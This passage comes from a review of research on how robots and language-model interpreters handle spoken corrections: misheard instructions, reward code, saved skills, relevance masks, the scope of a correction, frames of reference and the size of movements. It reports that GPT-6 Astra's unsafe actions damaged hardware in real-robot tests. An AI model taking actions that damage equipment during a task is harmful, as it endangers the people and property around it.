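If researchers had judged the interpreter by the robot's success, they would have scored a perfect interpretation at 7%. Someone using the robot at home would probably conclude that it hadn't understood her. Undoing an action has limits outside a simulator. Running the arm backwards does not put milk back in the carton, and she may not want the gripper to open over a hard floor.

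Zhang and colleagues also tested "misheard" requests, in which the policy received the wrong instruction and only the vision-language model had the right one. The model had to notice the mismatch and rewrite the instruction. With its help, Fast-WAM completed the right task in 96% of episodes and Cosmos Policy in all of them, whereas neither had completed any without it. In the object version of the test, however, Fast-WAM still delivered the right grocery 53% of the time when it was told to fetch the wrong one and left uncorrected. Presumably it recognised the scene from training and fetched what it had always fetched there, largely ignoring the instruction, so it did what the person wanted without interpreting the request.

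Whether the robot should undo its movements depends on why the instruction changed. If the model has only put the user's own request into plainer words, the robot may already be doing the right thing. When Zhang and colleagues tried undoing after every rewrite, success on reworded requests fell from 73% to 68%, and from 81% to 59% when the simulator also added a constant error to the robot's movements. For misheard requests, it was too late to undo once the model reported that the robot was on the wrong task, and Fast-WAM completed only 56% of them. The final version undoes the robot's movements the first time the model rewrites an instruction that was not the user's own. This works in the experiment because the system has a correct copy of the request to compare the instruction with. When a person says "the milk" halfway through the task, the interpreter has to work out whether she is clarifying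 her request or changing it.

Instructions are also a poor way to tell a policy *how* to move. Zhang and colleagues simulated a robot with a small fixed error in every movement and appended advice such as "push right, slightly" to the instruction. The advice cut the original Fast-WAM's success rate from 42% to 16%, and it moved the robot the same way even when they reversed its meaning. Without the movement error, appending a 38-word note with no useful content cut success from 96% to 51%. Fast-WAM reacted to the presence of extra words regardless of their meaning. After Zhang and colleagues trained it to take such advice through a separate input, success with the movement error reached 84%. In those tests the vision-language model worked out the advice itself by watching the robot, so they show that a policy can learn to use such advice, but not that the model can interpret a person who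 gives it.

Rewriting an instruction also leaves the robot's policy unchanged, so the next time someone says that the stove needs to be on, the model has to rewrite the sentence again.

### Program code

Code can express conditions, sequences and quantities, so it rules out less in advance. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), people typed remarks in a chat window beside a simulated robot, and a language model answered each one with a short program that defined a reward function. For a request to bring the red and green things together, one line of the program rewarded the robot for reaching the red object, and another rewarded a short distance between the red and green objects. A planner then searched in simulation for the movements that earned the most reward. The model could also chain several reward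 functions, with conditions that determined when the robot moved from one to the next.

The people in the study taught 78 tasks to five kinds of robot. They rated each reply good if the robot had responded correctly to their last remark, even if it had not finished the task. Few studies collect the speaker's own verdict on each interpretation, as this one did. Tasks with a higher share of good ratings also had higher success rates (r = 0.92). The ratings also reflect how well the robot carried out its program, because people judged what they saw it do, so a correct program would still have looked bad if the planner failed to carry it out.

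Liang and colleagues used the recorded conversations to train the model further, so that it learned to predict how a conversation would continue, including what the user might say next. During a session, the model generated several possible continuations, and the program used the first reply from the best one, favoring those that reached success quickly. On tasks that were not in the training data, this improved the success rate by 26.9% and reduced the average number of corrections from 2.4 to 1.9. Learning from how earlier misunderstandings were cleared up does not depend on the model they used, PaLM 2, which is long out of date.

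Liang and colleagues point out that "move a bit to the left" can call for different changes depending on who says it. They included usernames in the training data so the model could learn these differences. But their best results came from giving the most successful teachers a shared label and then treating every user as one of them, which improved success on new tasks for users in general. This is slightly discouraging for anyone who wants a robot that adapts to its owner.

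Reward code also needs exact weights, which the speaker never supplied. The example program assigns a weight of 1.0 each to reaching the red object and closing the gap, and the speaker has no reason to object until the two goals conflict.

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program that controls the robot through ready-made tools for finding objects, choosing a grasp and moving the arm. If the robot fails, a person says what to change, for example that the grasp was too high and the robot should pick the cup up by the rim. The model also receives an execution trace, a record of what the program did and what each tool returned, which helps it find the part of the program the remark applies to. It then rewrites the program and saves the lesson as a *skill*, a short rule or piece of code. Every saved skill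 goes into the prompt the next time the model writes a program.

One participant told the robot to keep moving down until the pasta box touched the shelf. None of ECLAIR's labels could express this instruction, and a list of good and bad positions would require knowing the shelf's height, but a program can express it as a simple loop. The program still depends on its tools, so if the tool that chooses grasps is unreliable, the robot can drop the cup even when the language model has correctly interpreted "grasp it from the top".

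On eight tasks with a real robot arm, Chen and colleagues allowed up to five attempts, with an expert's correction for each, and then tested the final program ten times. The average success rate was 81%, compared with 36% for the better of two VLA policies and 18% for an earlier code-writing system, but neither of these received any corrections. The comparison therefore shows that a system that can use an expert's advice beats systems that get none, but not how much of the advice the model interpreted correctly.

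In a smaller study with six people, the robot first had to stand a cup upright on a table and later a box upright on a shelf. With the skills saved from the same person's earlier session, the average number of requests for a correction fell from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial (p = 0.036). When participants could give no corrections during the second task, the robot failed for all six without the saved skills and succeeded for four with them. The two people for whom it still failed had each given only one correction on the first task. Chen and colleagues explain that a lucky first grasp needs no correction, so the robot doesn't learn how to handle an unlucky one later. With six people this is only a plausible account, but it suggests that a robot's early successes can leave gaps in what it learns from its teacher.

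When a system saves corrections for later use, any misreadings persist too. A bad label in ECLAIR affects one state, and later feedback can reverse it. If ARCHITECT saves a rule that the person did not mean, the rule goes into the prompt for every later program, including those for tasks she has not thought of yet. The ARCHITECT study might not have revealed such errors, because the system asked for a correction only when its own check of the task failed. If the box was upright on the shelf, the system would not have asked for a correction, even from someone who disliked *how* the robot had placed it. The saved rules are short and partly in plain language, though, so the robot could show the person each new one and ask whether it was what she meant.

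## Unstated objects, reasons and scope

A saved correction is only useful if the robot can determine what it refers to, why the person gave it and how far it applies. People leave much of this out because another person in the room could usually fill it in. "Stay away" omits the object, and "Not over the laptop!" omits the reason, which determines whether the robot should also avoid the phone. People rarely say whether a correction covers this cup or all cups, or whether it applies today or every day. The robot's next action often looks right even when the interpreter fills these gaps incorrectly, so a misreading can go unnoticed for a long time.

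### Finding the missing object

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combined short remarks with demonstrations. A robot arm carried a mug of coffee across a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. If someone guides the arm along a curved path and says "Stay away", the words don't identify what to avoid. The path doesn't either, because a curve around the laptop may also be a curve towards the person.

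The method builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function that would explain a person's demonstrations. It assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate paths with higher total reward, and models this with the same exponential form that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips. With few demonstrations, many reward functions fit equally well, and the algorithm may return one that rewards something the person never cared about.

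To find the missing words, Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5 a description of the scene, the remark, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two endpoints. The shortest path is the one the robot would take if nobody minded how it got there, so the model's task is to explain any difference between the two paths by writing a complete command. For example, if the demonstration rises high above the table but passes straight over the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". When two objects could explain the difference, the model writes a command for each, and the system trains on both.

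This comparison works only if the person's preference makes her demonstration differ from the shortest path. If she wants the mug kept close to the table, and the shortest path already runs close to it, the two will look alike and the comparison won't reveal her preference. It also requires a demonstration, which a teacher who calls out "Not there!" has not given, though an interpreter could perhaps use the movement she interrupted as the contrast.

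### Marking what matters

Once the command is complete, a second model, GPT-4o, turns it into a relevance mask. The robot's state consists of 19 numbers: 12 for the position and rotation of its gripper, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has a 1 for each coordinate of the gripper and the laptop and a 0 for everything else.

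The obvious way to use a mask is to set every unmarked number to zero before the reward model sees it. Hwang and colleagues instead left the numbers in place and added a penalty, the *masking loss*, to the training objective:

L = L_IRL + λ Σ (1 − m_j) | r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s) |

L_IRL measures how badly the reward function explains the demonstrations. The mask value m_j is 1 if feature j is relevant and 0 otherwise, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with a random number between 0 and 1 added to feature j alone. The sum runs over the features and the states in the demonstrations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the reward changes in response to a feature that the mask marks as irrelevant.

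Suppose the person happened to stand beside the laptop in every demonstration. A reward function that rewards avoiding the person fits the data as well as one that rewards avoiding the laptop. But if the first function changes by 2 points for each unit the person moves, shifting the person by 0.5 units changes the reward by 1 point. With λ at 10, the value in the simulated experiments, that adds 10 to the loss. The second function adds nothing to the loss because it doesn't depend on where the person is, so training favours it.

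If the model mistakenly leaves the laptop unmarked, a system that deletes unmarked features removes the laptop's position from the reward function's input, and no number of demonstrations can then teach the robot to keep away from it. The masking loss keeps the position in the input but penalizes the reward function for using it. Demonstrations can outweigh this penalty if they show clearly enough that the laptop matters.

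The simulated results fit this explanation. Deletion worked well with true masks but poorly with model-made ones, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The masking loss worked well with both. It generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference, while deletion needed up to 33% more demonstrations to reach comparable performance. A baseline that received the sentence but no mask needed 4.7 times as many on average.

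### How often the model was right

Hwang and colleagues tested ambiguous language on six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. A program removed either the object, leaving "Stay close", or the relation, leaving "Table". They scored the masks on *precision*, the share of marked features that were relevant, and *recall*, the share of relevant features that the model marked.

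| Instruction given to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| After clarification | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

High recall with low precision would be expected from a model that doesn't know which object the person means and marks them all. If a person wants the mug kept away from the laptop, marking the gripper's position and all three objects gives ten marks, six of which matter, so precision is 0.6 and recall is perfect. Clarification removed many of the needless marks, but even with clear instructions about a fifth were unnecessary. Recall fell slightly, by about as much as chance variation between runs would explain. But when the clarified command names the wrong object, the mask can leave out the right one, and deletion can't recover from that error.

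The clarified command was right 76.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 42% of the time, because there are three possible objects when the object is missing and two possible relations when the relation is missing. The test counted an answer as right if any of the model's suggestions matched, but the model made only 1.12 suggestions on average, so this leniency could have helped in at most about one case in eight. A larger concern is that Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained the reward models on the most accurate round, which a robot in use could not identify without knowing the correct answers. With that advantage, the full method had a win rate 21.4% higher than the baseline trained on the ambiguous words, where the win rate is how often the learned reward picks the better of two paths.

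Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences on a real arm, and reward models trained in simulation chose among the recorded paths. With the masking loss, regret was 44.8% lower than the baseline's when the language model made the masks and 59.4% lower with true masks. Mask errors therefore raised regret by about a third, from 40.6% to 55.2% of the baseline's. The reward models had learned from clear instructions, so these results support the masking loss but don't show whether the language model can work out what "Stay away" refers to.

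### The reason behind a correction

If the robot will later encounter other objects, it needs to know the reason for the feedback as well as which object the person meant. Someone who keeps a coffee cup away from her laptop may dislike having anything near it, or she may be worried about spills. The first reason would also rule out putting a stack of books near the laptop, and the second would rule out putting coffee near a phone.

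*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer a person's reason and apply it to objects the robot has never seen. The robot first learns a reward function from demonstrations, such as someone packing a paintbrush into a backpack. GPT-4o compares these with movements the person did not prefer and writes a sentence describing the person's intent, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model determines whether it plays the same role under that intent. If so, the program treats it as the paintbrush; if not, as a distractor. The original reward function then scores the result without retraining.

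The reason the model infers determines which objects count as similar. Modelling clay belongs with a paintbrush if the person is packing art supplies, but not if she is setting aside things for painting. Grouping by appearance would put the paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and grouping by name would put it with a toothbrush.

Across four tasks with more than 50 objects, Amin and colleagues measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT did about 20% better than the next best method at packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% better at carrying a mug and sweeping things away from a spill. One comparison method used the same language model without the inferred intent and often misclassified relevant objects as distractors, so GIFT's gain did not come only from the model's general knowledge of objects.

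Their check on the reasons was looser. They measured how similar the model's sentence was to the true intent, and compared that with the similarity of a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects". A reason slightly too broad or too narrow would probably pass. Amin and colleagues say that the model's level of abstraction varies unpredictably, and that GIFT has no way to abstain when uncertain. Because GIFT uses the same sentence for every new object, a mistake in it can affect all of them.

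### How far a correction reaches

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of situations in which a correction should apply its *reach*. In its example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and the person says "Not there." She may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. If the laptop is in the middle of the table the next day, the old spot is fine under the first rule but still wrong under the second.

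The robot can't choose between these rules from one correction. CRAFT multiplies each rule's probability by 0.95 if the rule predicted the person's verdict and by 0.05 if it did not. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the two rules start at 50% each, they are still at 50% after "Not there", because both predicted it. If the robot then tries the same spot after the laptop has moved, and the person accepts it, the laptop rule rises to 95%.

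But the robot gets that second verdict only if it tries the old spot, and not if it puts the glass somewhere else to be safe. A robot that applies a correction too narrowly will repeat its error in a new scene, and the person will correct it again, whereas if it applies the correction too broadly, it avoids things she would have been happy with and she may never find out.

Zhang and colleagues compared inferred rules with a memory of past corrections on 150 simulated tabletops, where a correct placement earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and doing nothing scored zero. Rules scored 0.059 points more per job than memory when every scene was new, and 0.033 less when scenes often repeated. CRAFT combines the two methods. It uses memory when the scene is nearly identical to an earlier one, and otherwise gives more weight to whichever method has predicted the person's verdicts better. On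 another 150 tabletops, it made 12.4 wrong placements per 100 jobs in new scenes, compared with 15.1 for memory alone. A program generated both the requirements and the verdicts, so these results don't show how people phrase or limit their corrections.

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that gives the language model much more control over how widely a correction applies. When a person interrupts the robot, GPT-4 first classifies the correction as being about the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or a movement ("Move a little bit to the right"). After the robot finishes, the model rereads the exchange and records what might be useful again. It keeps constraints and preferences from plan corrections, for instance that the robot can hold only one thing at a time,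 and details from movement corrections, such as the angle of the gripper and how far to pull a drawer. It stores each lesson under the name of the task.

For a new task, GPT-4 picks out earlier tasks with a similar meaning, and DROC then compares images of the objects and reuses the lesson from the one that looks most alike. Without the images, it can retrieve the wrong lesson. "Open the bottom drawer" resembles "open the top drawer", but a grip that works on a round knob won't work on a horizontal handle. In another test, the robot had to hang cups on a rack. An upright cup has to be turned over first and an upside-down one does not, so the robot needed the lesson from a cup in the same orientation, even if it had learned something different with a cup of the same colour.

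Robot constraints and user preferences are available for every task, so how the model classifies a correction determines which tasks it affects. If the model classifies a remark about one pair of scissors as a general preference, the remark will influence tasks that don't involve scissors.

On a real arm, DROC needed less than half as many corrections in the first round as an earlier system that treated each correction as a new instruction. In tests of whether preferences carried over to a new task, it needed 0.5 corrections on average, compared with 1 for a version that only recalled old plans. The samples were small, with three trials per scenario, and three of the researchers gave the corrections to movements themselves. In one scenario, DROC generalised a correction about putting scissors in a drawer to "User wants stationery in white drawer", which the robot then used when clearing the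 table. This counted as a success because Zha and colleagues had decided beforehand that the user meant all stationery. If the user had wanted only sharp things in that drawer, this generalisation would have been a misreading.

The system in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) deliberately broadens corrections. If a person says the robot hit the table while moving, the language model may store a rule to stay at a safe height above the table. That rule helps when the robot carries a plate, but it could interfere when the person asks it to wipe the table.

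### Right for the laptop, wrong for the phone

A stored correction can be wrong even when it produces exactly the right behaviour. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tests for this problem. Its system, FLEX, keeps a list of the features that the robot's reward function can use, and a language model edits the list after each remark. The model can *add* a missing feature, *generalise* one that is too specific, or *mask* one that doesn't matter.

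In the test, a robot arm carries a full cup of coffee, and the person wants the cup kept away from all electronics. She first mistakenly tells the robot to go near a wooden bowl, the only object she sees on the table, and the robot adds the bowl to its list of features. When a laptop appears, she says "Don't spill on my laptop", and the robot adds the laptop. Later, going near the bowl brings the cup towards the laptop, so she tells the robot to ignore the bowl, and it masks that feature.

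Next a phone appears, overlapping the laptop. The robot steers around both, and she says "Good, don't spill on my laptop." But the robot's list contains only the laptop. It missed the phone because the two were in the same place. When somebody takes the laptop away, the robot stops making the detour and carries the coffee over the phone. FLEX generalises the laptop feature to cover all electronics only after she objects again. Her earlier approval was sincere, but it did not show whether the robot's rule was broad enough.

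A robot could pass the test by learning to avoid electronics, but it could also pass by learning another rule, such as avoiding metal. The descriptions given to the language model listed the laptop and the phone as both electronic and metal, and the bowl as wooden. The table adds two scenes that were not in the test, for a person whose only worry is spilling coffee on electronics.

| Stored rule | Full cup, laptop and phone together | Full cup, phone alone | Full cup, metal tray | Empty cup, phone alone |
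|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Right | Coffee over the phone | Right | Right |
| Avoid metal objects | Right | Right | Needless detour | Needless detour |
| Avoid electronics | Right | Right | Right | Needless detour |
| Keep liquids away from electronics | Right | Right | Right | Right |

All four rules agree in the first scene, where the correction was given. The person will certainly notice when the first rule fails. The second and third only waste a little time, which she might attribute to the robot being slow.

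The correction is hard to interpret partly because it concerned both what the robot was carrying and what it was passing. The word "spill" in "Don't spill on my laptop" gives the reason for the correction, and that reason doesn't apply to an empty cup. An interpreter that stores only a distance to an object loses the reason.

In a simpler navigation task, where a score of 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst, FLEX scored at least 0.91 in all seven scenarios. A system that could only add features scored 0.59 when the correction called for generalising. When the model rewrote the whole list in one step, scores varied from 0.64 to 0.99. When the researchers tested each kind of edit separately on 105 trials, the model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors are independent, all three steps would be right for about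 83% of corrections.

Twelve people also corrected simulated robots in their own words, and they rated FLEX higher than two simpler systems at understanding their intent. The researchers had told them which preferences to teach, which were ones most people share, such as keeping candles away from paper. The researchers acknowledge that the model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone wants coffee kept away from a particular bowl because it was her grandmother's, the model has little basis for deciding which other objects matter. Asking her would probably help more than further reasoning by the model.

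### When a correction spills over

The clearest measurements of corrections applied too broadly come from text models. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) collected 100 pieces of feedback that should apply only in some situations, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. They gave each one to Mistral-7B, a small language model, and scored how much its answers changed. The ideal score is 1 where the feedback applies, meaning the model follows it much better than before, and 0 where it doesn't, meaning its answers stay the same.

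When the prompt included the feedback and an instruction to use it only where relevant, the model scored 0.677 for wanted change, where the feedback applied, and 0.503 for unwanted change, where it didn't. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback was relevant cut the unwanted change to 0.246, but it also cut the wanted change to 0.402, so the model became more careful about scope mainly by following the feedback less.

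Their own method, C3PO, trains the model on examples of where the feedback stops applying. GPT-4 writes requests that the feedback covers and near misses, which are similar requests that it does not cover. If the feedback is to answer specific Python questions with code alone, a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular would be a near miss. Training pushes the model towards revised answers for requests the feedback covers and towards its original answers for near misses and unrelated requests. C3PO scored 0.563 where the feedback applied and 0.150 where it did not.

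The person who gave the feedback never said which requests it applied to. GPT-4 set that scope, and the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests. If GPT-4 set the scope of a remark wrongly, the trained model would learn the error and still score well. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to apply feedback only within a given scope, but it doesn't show that the speaker intended that scope.

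Mistral-7B is also a weak model by current standards, so these figures are not estimates of spillover rates for robots. But ARCHITECT also puts its saved skills into the prompt whatever the task, and Chen and colleagues tested them only on a second task to which most of the lessons apply. A robot version of the near-miss test would use cases like the metal tray and the empty cup, and count how often the robot followed a correction that did not apply to them.

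### This time or always

Scope also includes how long a lesson stays true. DROC stored the lesson that the white shelf was full, which helped when the next task was to put a DVD on a shelf but becomes false once somebody removes a few books. A preference for milk over cola may last for years. The two lessons look alike in storage, so a robot that has only the sentences can't tell which one has expired.

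A longer memory can worsen a robot's performance when the person's wishes change. Zhang and colleagues changed the hidden rule halfway through some of their simulations without telling the robot. When scenes repeated often, CRAFT then did slightly worse than plain memory (0.298 points per job against 0.317) because it relied on old approvals of nearly identical scenes. In a separate study, deleting approvals that a new rejection contradicted raised its score from 0.351 to 0.378. A robot given the new rule would have scored 0.883.

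In a small comparison with a simulated robot, GPT-6.1 Sol kept a record of past examples and a set of rules it could rewrite. After the requirement changed, it made 4 wrong choices in 30 jobs, compared with 9 for CRAFT, although it sometimes ran out of time before deciding. Only three sequences included a change, so this evidence is tentative.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a general problem that is still open: how to keep what a correction expresses and extend it beyond the moment when someone said it. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, recommends storing each correction together with what the robot observed, what it changed and what happened next. Suppose a robot learned to push a jammed connector harder because it had measured high resistance. If the next connector is stuck because it is crooked, the robot can tell from the stored record that the reason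 for pushing harder is absent, whereas following only the rule to push harder would break the connector.

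## Wrong direction, size and timing

Even with the right reason for pushing harder, a robot still has to choose how hard, in which direction and for how long. Suppose an arm keeps closing its gripper just above a cup, and the person watching says "A little lower, just before you grasp." The robot needs an axis, a sign (up or down), a distance in its own units and a time window. The person's words specify the axis and the sign, but they give the distance only as "a little" and tie the timing to a grasp that may come at a different moment on each attempt.

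### Whose left?

The meaning of "left" depends on which way the speaker is facing, whereas "lower" means the same thing from anywhere in the room. If the person faces the robot across a table, her left is the robot's right. Moving the wrong way is worse than ignoring the correction, because a gripper that is 3 cm to one side of the cup and moves 3 cm in the wrong direction ends up 6 cm off.

Cameras add more viewpoints from which "left" can be defined. *MotorMind* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model (VLM) chooses a robot's movements. Its prompt has to define "left" twice. In a description of the scene, "left" means the left side of the image from a fixed camera. In the model's output, it means a movement along one axis of the robot's base. The prompt includes a warning that reaching something on the right of the image may not require moving right.

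Models do confuse these frames of reference. In an example from *Seeing Across Views* (2025), GPT-5 had to plan a movement from the viewpoint of the robot's left gripper. The correct move was "backward", but it chose "forward", which led to a collision with a cup. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlloEgo-VLM* that people often don't specify the frame of reference in their descriptions, and that VLMs then tend to answer inconsistently.

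Telling the model where the speaker was did little to reduce its errors about direction in *Contextual Observer Grounding* (Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk, 2026). The model saw up to 30 pictures of a simulated house, read a sentence such as "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed," and marked where the book would be. GPT-5.4's marks were off by an average of 0.315 of the image's width. The error was still 0.311 when the sentence named the floor lamp, which revealed the speaker's position. It fell to 0.189 only when the model received a picture taken from the speaker's viewpoint.

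Naming the position made almost no difference for any model tested on both versions, so the harder step seems to be working out what the scene looks like from there. The errors aren't strictly comparable, because the model marked a different picture when it was given the speaker's view. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and Shirasaka and colleagues found that working through the speaker's view step by step improved the results. A teacher can avoid the problem by naming a landmark, since "towards the laptop" means the same direction from every viewpoint.

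### How much is "a little"?

Even when the direction of a change is clear, the model still has to choose a number. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to increase the share of time that architects spend on innovation, and varied only the word for the size of the increase. The model typically chose 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and 45% for "moderately". These prompts did not state the current share, so the model had to choose a new share without knowing the starting point.

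When the prompts did state the current share, that share explained far more of the variation in the model's answers than the word did. At 75%, the model typically answered 80% for all ten words tested. At 89%, it nearly always raised the share for "drastically" but never changed it for "significantly".

Tabach tested only one model, on a task that did not involve a robot, and did not compare it with people. Some dependence on the current state is sensible, because "slightly lower" ought to mean a smaller movement when the gripper is already close to the table. But if a person switches from "slightly" to "somewhat" because the last change was too small, the robot may just repeat that change.

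Engineers often set the size of a change themselves instead of leaving it to the model. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), "Go slower" halves the robot's speed by default, and no remark can change a quantity by more than a factor of three. The prompt includes the previous exchange so that the model interprets "A little bit more" after "Go faster" as a further, smaller increase. The cap limits the damage from a misreading, but someone has to choose it in advance for every user.

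A cautious interpreter can move the robot too little. In *LLM Granularity for On-the-Fly Robot Control* (2024), "move the arm up" produced such small movements that the user had to keep repeating the request, while the arm followed exact instructions such as "rotate the base 90 degrees" without trouble. Evaluations can miss this problem. *Trajectory Adaptation using Large Language Models* (2025) excluded commands that lacked enough detail, which are the ones an interpreter is most likely to misread.

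### From a sentence to a push

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues ask how much one sentence can repair when the robot's policy is *frozen*, meaning that nothing changes it any more. A person watches a failed attempt once and writes a sentence. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, then translates each clause into a tuple with four entries:

(dimension, direction, magnitude word, time window)

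The dimension is one of three movement axes, one of three rotation axes, or the gripper. The direction is plus or minus one, and the magnitude word is "slightly", "more" or "much". If the person asks for more downward movement between one and two seconds into the attempt, the tuple is (z, −1, more, [1.0, 2.0]).

Their system, CorrectVLA, turns the tuples into a short *bias* that it adds to the policy's own commands:

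corrected command = a(t) + Σ w φ(t)

Here a(t) is the policy's command at time t for one dimension, and the sum runs over the clauses about that dimension. The weight w sets the size and sign of the push, and φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the window. "Slightly" allows a weight between 0.3 and 0.5 of the controller's largest step, "more" between 0.5 and 0.8, and "much" between 0.8 and 1. GPT-5 mini picks a value in the range. If it picks −0.6 for the example, and the policy's command is −0.2 when φ reaches 1, the arm receives −0.8.

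The bias ends after two seconds, and the policy continues without it from the arm's new position, which the camera images show. The bias therefore only has to bring the arm to a position from which the policy usually succeeds.

This format leaves the person to resolve many of the difficulties in a phrase like "a little lower, just before you grasp". She gives the timing in seconds and chooses one of three sizes. One of the corrections that Kwon and colleagues used, "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s", is almost a tuple already, so GPT-5 mini's translation task was easy. The paper gives no separate score for the translation.

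### Which failures a sentence can reach

Getting the size of a push right helps only if the size was the problem. To find out how often it is, Kwon and colleagues took two vision-language-action (VLA) policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both trained on the same 40 simulated household tasks, and ran them on 90 others. One annotator sorted the failures into four types. The percentages are shares of the instructions on which each policy failed at least once.

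| Type of failure | What the policy does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Misjudges a relative description, such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes the wrong object though the instruction names the right one | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but misjudges how far or how hard to move | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

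"The middle bowl" meant the middle one in a row of identical bowls on the table, but the policy took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. This is another viewpoint error, but not an interpreter's, because the instruction went straight to the policy without a language model translating it. Counting these failures against interpreters would make them look much worse than the evidence supports.

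A bias should be able to fix only execution misalignment, the only type that leaves the target and the plan intact. The types occur in similar shares for the two policies, which suggests that they are not specific to one design. But whether an error counts as misunderstanding or perception depends on how the instruction describes the object, and with a single annotator, it is unknown whether other people would classify the errors the same way.

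Kwon and colleagues wrote corrections only for execution misalignment and tested them on π0.5. On tasks π0.5 had trained on, replaying each task's correction on its failed attempts recovered 65 of the 139 failures. On unfamiliar tasks, it recovered 33 of 328. Those 33 were about half of the failures on the 13 instructions with execution misalignment, although only four of those instructions had a correction. The method worked best when a task failed the same way every time. It recovered 9 of 10 failures at putting a black bowl in the top drawer, but did worst at closing the top drawer, which failed differently on each attempt.

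The strongest results come from a real robot arm. After the researchers moved the robot's base, π0.5 kept missing its grasps. They wrote one correction for each failing run of ten trials, which took them 40 to 80 seconds.

| Task after the move | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object (each of two conditions) | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
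| Folding a shirt | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The gains are too large to be luck. Success on the shirt and box tasks stayed at zero because the policy completed at most one step of either task, and pushing the robot in one direction does not make it perform the missing steps.

### What the person supplied

Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini write the corrections itself. It watched video of the same failures and filled in the same four entries, with up to ten attempts to refine its answer, but recovered none of the failures. The model could turn a person's sentence into a working tuple in the same format, so it was missing the content. Kwon and colleagues think the person supplied a sense of how large the miss was in the robot's units and when it happened.

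That explanation is plausible, but the comparison favored the human corrections. The researchers wrote these themselves, used trial runs to choose what "slightly", "more" and "much" would mean, and revised the corrections that failed. The model was small and its prompt was basic. Someone new to the robot might also misjudge the size or timing, but there was no user study to test this. The experiment shows that experts can give corrections that a small model with a basic prompt can't, but it doesn't establish that people in general have this advantage over models in general.

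Better prompting might help with timing. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to watch a failed attempt and write a correction, and gives it a timeline of the attempt's physical phases. The model selects the phase in which the failure became unrecoverable, so it doesn't have to estimate seconds from a video. The timeline comes from a simulator, though, so a real robot would have to construct its own.

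Stronger models have made progress on a related problem, controlling the robot directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every movement target for a simulated two-armed robot on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks. After each movement, the model received new camera images and a report of how far the gripper was from its target. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.88% with the same controls. The gap between models is so large that GPT-5 mini's results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

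Astra was weak on the tasks that depend most on size and timing. It succeeded on only 4% of the precision tasks, compared with about 17% for the trained policy that did best overall, although it succeeded on 31% of the open-ended tasks, compared with 2% for that policy. In some failures, Astra appeared to interpret the task correctly but got the lift height, the approach angle or the timing of a correction wrong. The researchers stopped testing on real robots after unsafe actions damaged hardware.

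Astra sometimes corrected its own direction errors. Zhang and colleagues secretly altered the setup for eight pickups that Astra could do. It still completed six with the camera images mirrored left to right, and four with the axes of movement reversed. In one of the reversed trials, its output stated that its estimate of forward and back had been the wrong way round. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a model can recover from a sign error if it receives the result of each movement. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, had to produce its whole correction before the robot moved.

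*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports a somewhat higher 26.92% for Astra on RoboDojo. Part of Astra's weakness came from its controls. When *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) gave it a different interface, its success rate rose from 4% to 34% at picking an object off a moving conveyor and from 56% to 98% at sorting objects by type.

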